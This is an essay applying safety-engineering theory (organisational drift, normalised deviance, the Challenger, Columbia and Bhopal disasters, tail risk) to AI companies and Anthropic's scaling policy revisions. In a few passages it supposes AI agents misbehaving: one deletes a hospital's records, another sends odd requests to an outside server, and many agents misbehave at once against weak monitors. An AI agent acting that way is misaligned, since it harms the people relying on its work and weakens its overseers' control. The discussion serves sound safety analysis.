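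Medicine offers a test of this reply, because hospitals have borrowed safety practices such as checklists from aviation. Haynes and colleagues (2009) reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals introduced a surgical checklist. When 101 hospitals in Ontario later adopted checklists, Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths. The studies differed in many ways, so culture may not explain their different results. But a practice that works in a carefully supported trial can achieve much less as a routine requirement.

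Some HRO practices should be easier for AI companies to adopt than others. Staff can report a near miss or pause a test without understanding why a model behaved as it did, as long as nobody punishes them for it. Sensitivity to operations is much harder, because staff have to recognise when a model's behaviour has no harmless explanation, and they can't learn that from better reporting channels.

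## Drift toward failure: Rasmussen, Dekker and Vaughan

An organisation that works safely can become dangerous without anyone deciding to take more risk. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, described the pressures that push everyday work toward danger. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, described how this happens in small steps, and the American sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why the people involved often see nothing wrong.

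### Rasmussen's safety boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) pictures work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the company, crossing the second makes the workload unbearable, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe. Managers push work away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and staff avoid overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures tend to move work toward the safety boundary.

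People can usually tell when money or energy is running out, but they rarely know exactly where the safety boundary is. Layered defences hide it further, because a lapse in one layer has no immediate effect. Suppose three independent layers each miss 10% of dangerous events, and ten such events occur a year. An accident would happen about once a century. If two of the layers slowly worsened until each missed half, the average wait would fall to four years, but a company might still see several years without an accident.

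The boundary for one person also depends on what other people do. Rasmussen studied the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for its design, harbours, cargo, passengers, timetable and crew had each tried to keep costs down, and none could easily see how their decisions combined. He concluded that several major accidents, including this one, came from a systematic shift under competitive pressure. On this view, the failures that Reason pictures as holes in slices of cheese are not independent and do not coincide by chance.

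Rasmussen considered three remedies. A company can widen its safety margin, but people may use up the extra margin, as drivers may when they get better brakes. It can campaign for a safety culture, which works only as long as the campaign continues. He preferred the third remedy, which is to identify the boundary, make it visible to workers and let them practise near it. Hendrycks's summary in the textbook emphasizes enforcing boundaries more, which is difficult if nobody can see them.

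### Six levels and AcciMap

Rasmussen divided the control of a hazard into six levels: government, regulators, the company, its management, its staff and the work itself. Laws and plans pass down through the levels, and reports pass up. He warned that technology changes faster than management, and management faster than law.

An AcciMap is a diagram that places the conditions behind an accident at these levels and links them with arrows. In Rasmussen's example, a lorry left a snowy road and spilled oil into a drinking water supply. The map includes a boulder beside the road, the driver's speed, competition between haulage companies and national transport policy. Rasmussen adjusted the levels to suit the accident, adding one for local government.

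An AcciMap for an AI agent that destroys a hospital's records might contain these conditions:

| Level | Contributing condition |
|---|---|
| Government | No law requires hospitals to have a fallback for AI agents |
| Regulators | Inspectors check data security but not agents' permissions |
| Company | The hospital wants to stop paying for two databases |
| Management | Managers cancel a trial run to meet the deadline |
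| Staff | An engineer approves the agent's requests without reading them |
| The work | The agent deletes old files before copying them |

The map draws attention to the deadline and the missing fallback as well as the agent, but it does not show which condition mattered most. It also leaves out the company that built the model. That company has its own managers, staff and deadlines, so analysts would need a second set of levels for it. One of its decisions could also contribute to accidents at many hospitals.

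Rasmussen wanted analysts to study these decision-makers before an accident too, and to ask whether each one has clear safety goals, accurate information, the necessary skills and enough commitment to act.

### Small steps and accepted warnings

Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) focuses on how danger builds up over time. Many small changes each make operations slightly less safe, a process Hendrycks calls "decrementalism". If ten changes each raised the risk of an accident by 20%, the risk would end up about six times as high (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). A manager who compared each change only with the previous arrangement would never see an increase above 20%. Changes can also interact, so the true increase may be larger than the one calculated from separate estimates.

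Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance in her study of the Challenger launch. NASA had come to accept damage to the rocket seals because earlier shuttles had returned safely. Each time an organisation survives a warning sign, its members find the sign easier to accept, until they treat it as part of normal operation. This can happen without anyone breaking rules or knowingly risking lives. The engineers and managers who approved the Challenger launch believed it was safe.

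Drift is hard for an auditor to find. Rasmussen observed that workers almost never follow instructions to the letter, which is why "working to rule" can serve as a form of strike. An auditor who counts broken rules may therefore find many harmless shortcuts and miss a dangerous practice that managers have formally approved.

### Four mechanisms at AI companies

In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues applied these ideas to frontier AI companies. They identified four mechanisms in past disasters and looked for each of them in AI development:

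| Mechanism | Past case | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Boeing modified the 737 because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft to compete with Airbus | Companies race one another, and the United States races China |
| False assurance from past success | NASA treated earlier shuttle flights as proof of safety | Companies treat benchmark scores and uneventful releases as proof of safety |
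| Structural secrecy, in which the division of work keeps warnings from those who could act | Operators at Three Mile Island handled small faults informally | Safety researchers have resigned, saying their companies put products first |
| Eroded independent oversight | Boeing's employees did much of the regulator's safety analysis of the 737 MAX | Companies write, test and enforce their own safety policies |

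Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their historical cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to disaster. They chose the cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and all three ended badly. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in five industries. To estimate the danger, researchers would need to know how many organisations faced the same pressures and stayed safe.

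The AI evidence is indirect too. Resignations show that some employees disagreed with their companies, but not that warnings failed to reach decision-makers. A change in testing practice would be more direct evidence of production pressure. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days.

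"Eroded" is also a questionable description of AI oversight, which may be too weak but was never strong. Barkett and colleagues themselves call AI governance embryonic, and California and the European Union both added to it in 2025.

Barkett and colleagues admit that they "cannot offer a smoking gun", because the full evidence for this kind of failure exists only after a disaster. Engineers could inspect a shuttle's seals, but AI developers often can't tell a worrying anomaly from normal behaviour. AI companies also employ large safety teams and discuss these dangers more openly than NASA or Boeing did. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough if the organisational pressures remain, but they accept that this is hard to verify.

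### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that would keep risks acceptable. The company dropped this language on 24 February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched.

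The company's central argument is that one developer cannot control the total risk. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the public case for action.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
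- Some of the safeguards required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) adds a reason that bears on drift. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, saw "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because the opposite finding could have forced Anthropic to pause. Karnofsky does not think the company made unreasonable judgements, but expects risk assessments to be more honest without the threat of a pause. Rasmussen warned that excessive safety margins tend to deteriorate under pressure, and thought that working close to a *known* boundary could be safer. His argument only partly supports Anthropic, because the company's tests could not locate the boundary.

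Critics think Anthropic relaxed a rule just as it was becoming burdensome. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary, objects that the company may now release a potentially unsafe model if someone else has done so first, and asks why any other developer should keep a commitment that Anthropic would not. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic's default used to be strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them, but is now weaker safeguards, which it raises if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. This resembles the change at NASA, where engineers who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe.

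Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the new policy more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy had an escape clause. The company kept its existing safeguards and promised regular risk reports, which also cover internal models that pose significant extra risk. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

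Later events support both readings. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, which gives it many new investors to satisfy. Hendrycks is a party to the dispute, because his Center for AI Safety led a statement against the company the day before the sale. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that, eleven days after the sale, the company announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety could keep up. Dropping the commitment did not stop the company from pausing. However, the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it wants, and a pause in general release need not slow training or internal use.

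### Telling drift from learning

Barkett and colleagues propose a test that researchers could carry out before any accident. If a company is learning, its policy revisions should follow new safety information. If it is normalising risk, they should follow competitive events, become more permissive and give more room to exceptions based on what rivals do. Anthropic's record of changes, together with Williams and Freund's comparison, gives a mixed picture:

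| Revision | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Fewer full evaluations, and a broader exception if rivals lack equivalent safeguards | A new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | A new threshold for helping states develop weapons |
| May 2025 | The security standard no longer covers any sophisticated insiders | None listed |
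| February 2026 | No general commitment to pause | Regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |

Anthropic gave safety reasons for many of the looser rules. For example, it said that evaluations every three months had left teams too little time for thorough testing. The May 2025 change is a useful case for the test because it came in the same month that Anthropic first activated the standard. The company explained that users bypassing a model's safeguards were a more likely danger than employees stealing the model. A critic could reply that Anthropic narrowed the standard just when the company had to meet it.

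The test does not settle whether the February 2026 change was drift or learning, because Anthropic argues that competition is relevant to safety. If a pause would let less careful developers take the lead, responding to rivals is a form of learning. Researchers would have to examine that claim separately, for instance by checking whether rivals caught up or moved further ahead when a company delayed a model, and whether those rivals had weaker safeguards.

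One company's history is also too short for firm conclusions. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had gone through eight revisions. If each revision were equally likely to make the policy looser or stricter overall, there would still be about a 14% chance that at least six of the eight made it looser. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar policies, which would provide more data, although many of these companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's. Having readers rate the strictness of each version without knowing the order would reduce bias.

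Policies are also weaker evidence than daily practice. A company could record how often managers grant exceptions, how often it moves a threshold after a model comes close to it, and how many safety objections change a decision. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies document every safety objection and answer it in writing, which would produce some of this evidence. Testing time is harder to interpret, since better tools can make tests both faster and more thorough. Auditors could check how thorough the tests are by secretly giving evaluators models with known faults and counting how many of the faults they catch. They should compare the results with a fixed baseline, because comparing them with the previous year's would hide a slow decline.

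### Drift in society as a whole

Hendrycks extends the idea of drift from single organisations to civilisation. In his example, competition leads an AI company to spend less on information security, a powerful model leaks, and someone uses it to release a deadly pathogen. No step has to be catastrophic on its own. He adds that war could make people neglect AI safety, and that moderate harms such as disinformation could grow until they support totalitarian rule. He therefore recommends broad measures alongside ones aimed at particular dangers.

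In this general form, the theory is very hard to test. A decade without a catastrophe is consistent with it, because the drift may not have gone far enough yet. A large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to study its causes. Society also has no single safety boundary. Rasmussen thought researchers had to study control separately for each type of hazard, because different hazards need different controls.

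The pathogen example is easier to test, partly because it is a simple chain of events. Researchers could check whether companies under more competitive pressure spend a smaller share of their budgets on security, and whether those that spend less have more models stolen. They would also have to account for opposing pressures, such as new laws and public alarm. If security spending held steady as competition grew, this route to catastrophe would look less likely, but others could remain possible.

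## Challenger, Columbia and Bhopal as teaching cases

Teachers usually explain drift and safety culture through a few famous disasters. AI safety writers most often use the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They use Columbia, the second shuttle that NASA lost, and the Bhopal gas leak much less often. Yet Columbia is better evidence than Challenger that drift can return after an inquiry, and Bhopal is better evidence that layered safeguards can fail together.

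### Challenger, 1986

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where two rubber O-rings had to keep hot gas from escaping. When a booster ignites, the gap in the joint widens within about 0.6 seconds, and the rings must spring back quickly enough to fill it. Rubber springs back more slowly when cold, and a ring at 24°C is five times as responsive as one at −1°C. The air at launch was 2°C, about 8 degrees colder than at any earlier launch.

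Smoke puffed from the joint less than a second after ignition, and a flame appeared at 58 seconds. The escaping gas burned into the external fuel tank, and the shuttle broke up, mainly because of aerodynamic forces.

The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. After damage appeared on early flights, managers began to set limits on how much damage they would accept. In March 1984 they approved a launch on the grounds that gas could erode at most 2.3 mm of a ring, and that a ring with 2.4 mm missing had still sealed in a test. In April 1985 a ring in another of the booster's joints lost 4.3 mm and never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, then placed a formal constraint on further launches. He waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last. The Rogers Commission found that the senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the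 constraint or the waivers.

On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, told NASA by teleconference not to launch with the O-rings below 12°C, the lowest temperature they had been at on any previous flight. One NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. During the break, a senior manager told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then reversed its advice. Lund testified that NASA normally wanted proof that the shuttle was ready, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". According to the Rogers Commission, nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

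The managers also examined only part of the evidence. They compared the temperatures of flights with damaged rings, which showed no pattern, and left out the flights without damage. The Rogers Commission put the two groups together:

| Temperature of the joint | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 19°C or above | 3 | 17 |
| 17°C or below | 4 | 0 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage is

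(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

or about 1 in 300. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who argued hardest against the launch, had no such figure. When NASA asked him to quantify his concerns, he said he couldn't.

Investigators disagreed about the main organisational failure. The Rogers Commission emphasised poor communication and a flawed decision-making process. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) instead blamed years of poor technical decisions by people who already had the information. The two accounts can be reconciled, because NASA headquarters had received a detailed briefing on the damaged O-rings in August 1985, but the engineers' warning about the cold never reached the top officials.

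An AI company could repeat several of these mistakes when it releases a model. It might raise its limit on deceptive behaviour each time a new model exceeds it without causing harm. It might ask a worried evaluator to prove that the model is dangerous. Or it might study only the tests in which the model misbehaved, and so miss the conditions that set those tests apart.

### Columbia, 2003

Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003 as it returned from a 16-day mission, and all seven people on board died. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external tank and broken through the heat protection on the left wing. Foam had hit shuttles before without destroying one, and NASA had come to accept the strikes as routine.

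Engineers noticed the strike while Columbia was in orbit. bad.technology's *Columbia Breaks Apart on Re-entry* recounts that they asked for satellite or ground-based pictures of the damage, but managers refused. Without pictures, the managers relied on earlier shuttles having survived other strikes, which was weak evidence about this one.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which ran the official inquiry, published its *Report Volume I* in August 2003. The board considered NASA's management practices "as much a cause of the accident as the foam". It also questioned whether Congress and the White House had given NASA enough money to run the shuttle safely.

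The board that investigated the Columbia accident found the same kinds of causes as the Challenger investigation. In 1986 the Rogers Commission wrote that managers were determined to prove the shuttle "operational" and may have forgotten that it was still in development. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board's 2003 findings, which list schedule pressure and the mistaken view of the shuttle as operational among the organisational causes. Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that the board wanted an independent engineering authority and had no confidence that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years.

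AI companies also sell models as finished products while their researchers are still working out how the models behave. Suppose a monitoring team sees an agent sending odd requests to an outside server, as other agents have done without causing harm. Reading the agent's full logs would be like photographing Columbia's wing. The team should be able to get those logs without permission from the manager whose product might have to be withdrawn.

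### Bhopal, 1984

The Union Carbide pesticide plant at Bhopal, India, stored methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid. On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a storage tank and reacted with the chemical. At 11 pm an operator noticed that the pressure was higher than normal but still within the tank's working range, according to *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, an account by the HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Soon after midnight a relief valve opened, and a cloud of gas drifted over nearby housing. The Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019) puts the death toll at 4,000 or more.

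The plant had many safeguards against such a release. The National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) and a longer list from Engineers Ireland describe their condition that night:

| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Slow any reaction in the tank | Off |
| Temperature alarm | Warn operators | Not working |
| Spare tank | Take liquid from the full tank | Not empty |
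| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas | Inactive, and too small for this release |
| Flare tower | Burn escaping gas | Disconnected for maintenance |
| Water curtain | Wash gas out of the air | Reached 10 metres, but the stack was 30 metres high |

An engineer who multiplied the usual failure rates of these safeguards would have badly underestimated the danger, only partly because the failures had shared causes. Failure rates describe equipment that is in service. The Bhopal Medical Appeal's *UCC's Report* notes, quoting Union Carbide's own investigation, that the refrigeration had been off since June, so its chance of failing was 100%. The tank was at 15 to 20°C instead of about 0°C, which left operators much less time to respond. The scrubber and the water curtain could not have contained this release even in perfect working order, though a test with a small leak might have shown that both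 were reliable.

The company had also received a warning in September 1984, when a safety survey of its West Virginia plant raised the possibility of a runaway reaction in stored methyl isocyanate. *Rethinking Bhopal* points out that engineers had used that plant's blueprints to build the one in Bhopal. In *The Crime of Union Carbide*, Jayaprakash asks why the parent company did not alert Bhopal. The question is reasonable, although the Bhopal Medical Appeal, which published both articles, raises money for survivors and is not neutral.

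How the water got into the tank is still disputed. An article in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, discusses whether the cause was operator error or sabotage. Working refrigeration would have slowed the reaction in either case. The cause matters for assigning blame, but it matters more for estimating risk, because a saboteur can choose a night when the safeguards are off.

The case gives AI companies a reason to count the safeguards that are working, not just those they have installed. A company may switch off a filter for trusted customers, or leave a monitor out of an internal experiment because it slows the work down. Each exception can seem reasonable to the team that makes it. A central record of which safeguards are active for each model would show when several exceptions overlap, and the company could halt a model automatically when too few safeguards remain active. It should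 also test its safeguards against large failures, such as a thousand agents misbehaving at once, since a monitor that copes with one agent may be overwhelmed by many.

Most of the dead at Bhopal were people who happened to live near the plant, unlike the astronauts killed in the shuttle disasters, who knew that spaceflight is dangerous. Many people whom an AI accident could harm are in a similar position to the Bhopal residents, because they have no say in how AI companies run their models.

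### Errors in the AI versions

Grey and Segerie write in their textbook chapter that "a missing O-ring seal caused an explosion", citing the Rogers Commission. But both rings were in place. Investigators recovered part of the joint and found marks showing that the rings had continued to seal it away from the point where it burned through. They also found no flight hardware outside the shuttle's design specifications. The mistake changes the lesson, because better inspection before launch would have prevented an accident caused by a missing part. In the real joint, every part could have passed inspection because the fault was in the design, and managers had accepted the risk despite warnings.

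The 2023 survey of catastrophic AI risks by Hendrycks and colleagues uses Challenger to argue that disasters happen even without competitive pressure. The space race with the Soviet Union had faded by 1986, but NASA was selling launches to satellite companies. It planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, although the Rogers Commission found that just nine flights in 1985 had strained the system. The House Committee on Science and Technology concluded that this push for more flights directly contributed to unsafe launches. It described NASA as trying to become a "quasicompetitive business operation" and accepted that Congress had added to the pressure by expecting "internationally competitive flight costs". Vaughan's study also includes economic and political pressure in its explanation.

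The survey mentions that NASA put the pace of launches ahead of safety, but not where the pressure to launch came from. It also presents Chernobyl as free of external pressure, whereas *Unsafe at any AUC* describes Soviet leaders demanding faster construction of reactors. On the night of the accident, the plant's staff had delayed a safety test for hours so that nearby factories could meet their production quotas. The survey's general claim may still be true, since a careless organisation can have an accident without any rivals, but neither case is good evidence for it. An AI company with customers waiting for its next model has more in common with NASA in 1986 than the survey suggests.

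*Unsafe at any AUC* also contains an error, though it does not affect the paper's argument. It places the physicist Richard Feynman's demonstration with a cold O-ring before Congress, but Feynman gave it as a member of the presidential commission.

Columbia and Bhopal are largely absent from the AI teaching material. Hendrycks's chapter on safety engineering does not appear to use either, and Grey and Segerie's section on accidents uses neither. The organisational chapter of the 2023 survey draws on Challenger, Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and a Soviet anthrax leak. *Unsafe at any AUC* names Bhopal in its abstract, but its table of lessons includes neither disaster. Students who learn about layered defences therefore miss Bhopal, the disaster that best shows how a whole set of layers can be out of action.

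### Hindsight

People who know how a story ends tend to overestimate how easily others could have predicted it. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, summarises the Rogers Commission's view that managers had failed to prevent a "predictable accident". The evidence was less clear on the night of the teleconference. Gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 24°C, which seemed to count against the theory that cold was to blame. Boisjoly himself had been comfortable with flying in normal temperatures.

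The House committee was also concerned about cracked turbine blades in the main engines and about the shuttle's brakes, and it found that managers received so much information that they had trouble picking out what was important. If an engine had failed first, students today might be reading that NASA ignored the turbine blades.

If every launch goes ahead with 50 unresolved warnings, and one launch in 25 ends in disaster because of one of them, the average warning has a 1 in 1,250 chance of causing a disaster on that launch. A manager who stopped for every warning would never launch anything, so advice to "listen to the engineers" is not enough. The decision to launch was therefore harder than it looks in hindsight. That does not excuse it, though, because the rings stood out from most other problems. NASA had classed the joint as having no backup, the damage had exceeded predictions, and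 the manufacturer's own engineers had advised against the launch.

Teachers can reduce this bias by disguising the case. They could give students the evidence available the night before the accident, mixed with evidence of other faults, and ask for a decision before revealing what happened. An AI version could use real test results from a model release, including alarming ones that turned out to be harmless.

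### The missing safe cases

A course that studies only disasters cannot show how often the same conditions occur in organisations that stay safe. Managers made a similar mistake before the Challenger launch when they studied only the flights with damaged O-rings.

If 80% of disasters followed a period of schedule pressure, this would suggest that pressure causes disasters only if pressure was less common in similar projects that stayed safe. If 80% of the safe projects were also under pressure, the figure would be no reason to think so. If only 40% were, projects under pressure would be about six times as likely to end in disaster as other projects, provided that disasters are rare. Studying the disasters in more detail can't show how common pressure was in the safe projects.

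Comparisons within one organisation are more informative. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which checks the quality of work on submarine hulls. The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine at sea, but it lost the USS *Scorpion* in 1968 after cutting safety work from its overhaul to return it to service faster. The paper counts the *Scorpion* as covered by the programme, but the Navy had put off the work needed to certify it. One loss is very little evidence, but the certified submarines at least provide a comparison. AI companies could compare their own releases in the same way if they recorded how much testing each model received and how many serious faults appeared afterwards, including for rushed releases that went well.

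### One disaster, several explanations

Writers have used Challenger to support quite different theories, and each theory would lead an AI company to make different changes:

| Explanation of Challenger | What an AI company might change |
|---|---|
| Warnings did not reach the top (Rogers Commission) | Send evaluators' objections directly to executives |
| Managers knew about the fault and made poor technical decisions (House committee) | Fix known faults before the next release |
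| People had come to see the damage as normal (Vaughan) | Ask outsiders to review which problems the company accepts |
| Accidents are inevitable in complex systems (2023 survey) | Limit the damage that any failure can do |

A case that fits every theory cannot show which one is right. Normal accident theory is the least convincing explanation for Challenger, since Perrow himself did not class it as a normal accident. Columbia partly tests the other explanations. If poor communication had been the whole problem, better reporting should have been enough to prevent a second accident. NASA again came to accept a known danger, which fits Vaughan's explanation better. But two accidents at one agency are a small sample, and the Columbia investigators knew the Challenger findings, so they were likely to notice similarities.

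### Six unlearned lessons

*Unsafe at any AUC*, published in July 2026, argues that AI developers are ignoring what earlier disasters should have taught them. Its title adapts that of *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about the car industry. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of a model's performance. The paper names six lessons:

| Lesson | Past examples | Signs in AI |
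|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Challenger, Three Mile Island | Developers treat good test scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives work against safety | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Constant rushing uses up safety margins | Chernobyl, USS *Scorpion* | Companies talk of a race and release unfinished products |
| People hide bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Managers sideline research on harms |
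| Safe parts do not guarantee a safe system | Chernobyl | Developers rely on filters and guard models |
| Designers pass responsibility to users | Uber's self-driving car, Air France 447 | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

Silicon Valley Bank is an especially useful comparison for AI companies that test their own models. When a test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank, its risk staff changed the assumptions in their model, much as NASA had raised its limits on damage to the shuttle's O-rings. Rates rose, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years after the test.

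The evidence that AI developers have not learned these lessons is weaker than the evidence from the disasters. The table lists the signs in AI but not how common they are, and the paper's documented examples are mostly of older or narrower systems, such as a hospital algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients. OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that safety concerns can sometimes stop a release. The paper also cites Hendrycks's 2021 work as assuming that AI is too new for traditional ideas about safety, but his 2024 textbook takes the opposite view.

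The paper is more persuasive about remedies. It warns that an official critic achieves little if colleagues see the criticism as a formality or the critic has no influence over the decision. Boisjoly had expertise and spoke up repeatedly but had no power to stop the launch.

It also describes the "error budget", a method that technology companies already often use to keep large online services running. Managers agree in advance to a limit on failures, and if a service exceeds it, the company delays new features until the service is stable again. Senior managers can usually override the rule, but engineers then have to write a review of what happened, so each override creates extra work.

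NASA's launch constraint was also meant to stop flights until engineers had dealt with a problem, but Mulloy could waive it himself, and his waivers did not reach the officials who approved the launch. An AI company could avoid this weakness by having someone outside the project approve every exception to its release rules, and by reporting each exception to its directors. Companies keep to error budgets partly because they lose customers when failures occur. When failures would mostly harm other people, as at Bhopal, *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends outside pressure such as regulation.

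## Tail risk and black swans

Most industrial accidents do little damage, but a few, like the one at Bhopal, do an enormous amount. Hendrycks ends his chapter on safety engineering with tail events, which are rare but have very large effects, and black swans, which are tail events that hardly anyone expected. Because such events can happen, a system's past record is a poor guide to its future.

### Thin and long tails

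The tail of a distribution contains its extreme values. Human height has thin tails, so nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult, and the tallest 10% of a group account for only slightly more than 10% of its total height. Musicians' income has a long tail. Hendrycks reports that the most successful 1% of artists earn about 77% of the revenue.

Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) illustrates the difference between thin and long tails with height and wealth. If two people chosen at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, each is most likely about 2.05 metres tall. If they have a combined wealth of $36 million, one of them probably has nearly all of it. Similarly, a very large total loss probably comes from many moderate events when tails are thin, and from a single extreme event when they are long.

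The Pareto distribution is a standard example of a long tail. If the smallest possible event has size 1, the chance that an event is larger than *x* is

P(X > x) = x^(−α)

The tail exponent α determines how quickly large events become rare, so a smaller exponent means a longer tail. If α is above 1, the mean is α/(α − 1), and the top fraction *q* of events accounts for q^(1 − 1/α) of the total. With an exponent of 3, for example, the top 1% of events account for 0.01^(2/3), or about 5%, of the total.

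| Tail exponent | Median | Mean | Size that 1 event in 100 exceeds | Size that 1 in a million exceeds | Share of the total from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 100 | 5% |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 66 | about 285,000 | 66% |
| 1 | 2 | Infinite | 100 | 1,000,000 | Undefined |

The medians are similar, so an analyst who saw only typical events could hardly tell these distributions apart. When the tail exponent is 1 or below, the mean is infinite. Any sample still has a finite average, but it tends to keep rising as larger events occur. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) puts the exponent for pandemic deaths below 1. A pandemic cannot kill more people than exist, so the true mean is finite, but it depends mostly on how bad the worst cases could be.

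### Why past averages mislead

If an analyst averages 100 past events from the distribution with exponent 1.1, there is a 37% chance that none of them belongs to the largest 1%. In that case, the average will probably be around 4 instead of 11. Taleb and colleagues report that with an exponent of about 1.13, an average must include 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a bell curve.

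Hendrycks shows with a bet how much a small error in a probability can matter. A player nearly always wins $15 but loses $10,000 one time in 1,000:

0.999 × $15 − 0.001 × $10,000 = $4.99

If the chance of losing is really 0.3%, the result changes sign:

0.997 × $15 − 0.003 × $10,000 = −$15.05

A player would not quickly learn the difference from experience, since even at the worse odds the chance of winning 300 times in a row is 41%. Hendrycks concludes that such cost-benefit analysis makes no sense without accurate probabilities. The calculation can still be run in reverse to find the chance of losing at which the bet breaks even, which is about 0.15%. A player should decline the bet without good evidence that the chance is lower. An AI company could similarly work out how unlikely a disaster must be for a release to be worthwhile, then ask whether its tests could show that.

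Hendrycks also borrows Taleb's example of a turkey. People feed and shelter the turkey every day, so all its experience suggests that they are kind, until they take it to the slaughterhouse. Someone who faces a long-tailed risk needs far more data, but more days of feeding would only have made the turkey more confident. It needed a better theory of why people keep turkeys.

### Two definitions of a black swan

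Europeans used to believe that all swans were white, until Dutch explorers found black ones in Australia in 1697. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*, Taleb gives a black swan three features:

- It lies outside normal expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to it.
- It has an extreme impact.
- People explain it afterwards in a way that makes it seem predictable.

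Hendrycks defines a black swan more loosely, as a tail event that was largely unpredictable to most people before it happened. By this definition, COVID-19 was a black swan, even though epidemiologists had warned governments for years. The web page for the chapter in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* describes black swans more strictly, as "essentially unpredictable unknowns", which would exclude COVID-19.

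For Taleb, whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. A turkey's slaughter surprises the turkey but not the butcher, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 surprised the victims but not the attackers. He uses "grey swan" for an event that is rare and extreme but consistent with a known statistical pattern. A severe pandemic would be a grey swan to someone who knows that pandemic deaths have a long tail.

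### Whether an AI catastrophe can be a black swan

The AI disasters that people discuss most are poor candidates for black swans because they would not come as a complete surprise, though their probability may be very uncertain. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika cited estimates that put existential risk from AI over the next century in the single-digit percentages, and California has since passed a law that addresses catastrophic AI risk. Such disasters are what Hendrycks calls known unknowns, dangers that people are aware of but do not fully understand.

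Hendrycks argued in 2024 that some AI disasters would still be black swans because most of the public had not heard of them. That was reasonable under his looser definition, but it becomes less so as more people learn of them. He also writes that there are good theoretical reasons to believe "a black swan is on the cards". This makes sense only if he expects some surprise without knowing which one, since a particular event he had good reason to expect would not surprise him.

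People can foresee a kind of disaster without foreseeing how it will happen. Many people worry that an AI agent could cause a catastrophe, but the sequence of actions that leads to it might surprise all of them. The GPT-2 accident was a small example. Researchers knew that a faulty reward could produce bad behaviour, but they did not foresee that a flipped sign would do so overnight.

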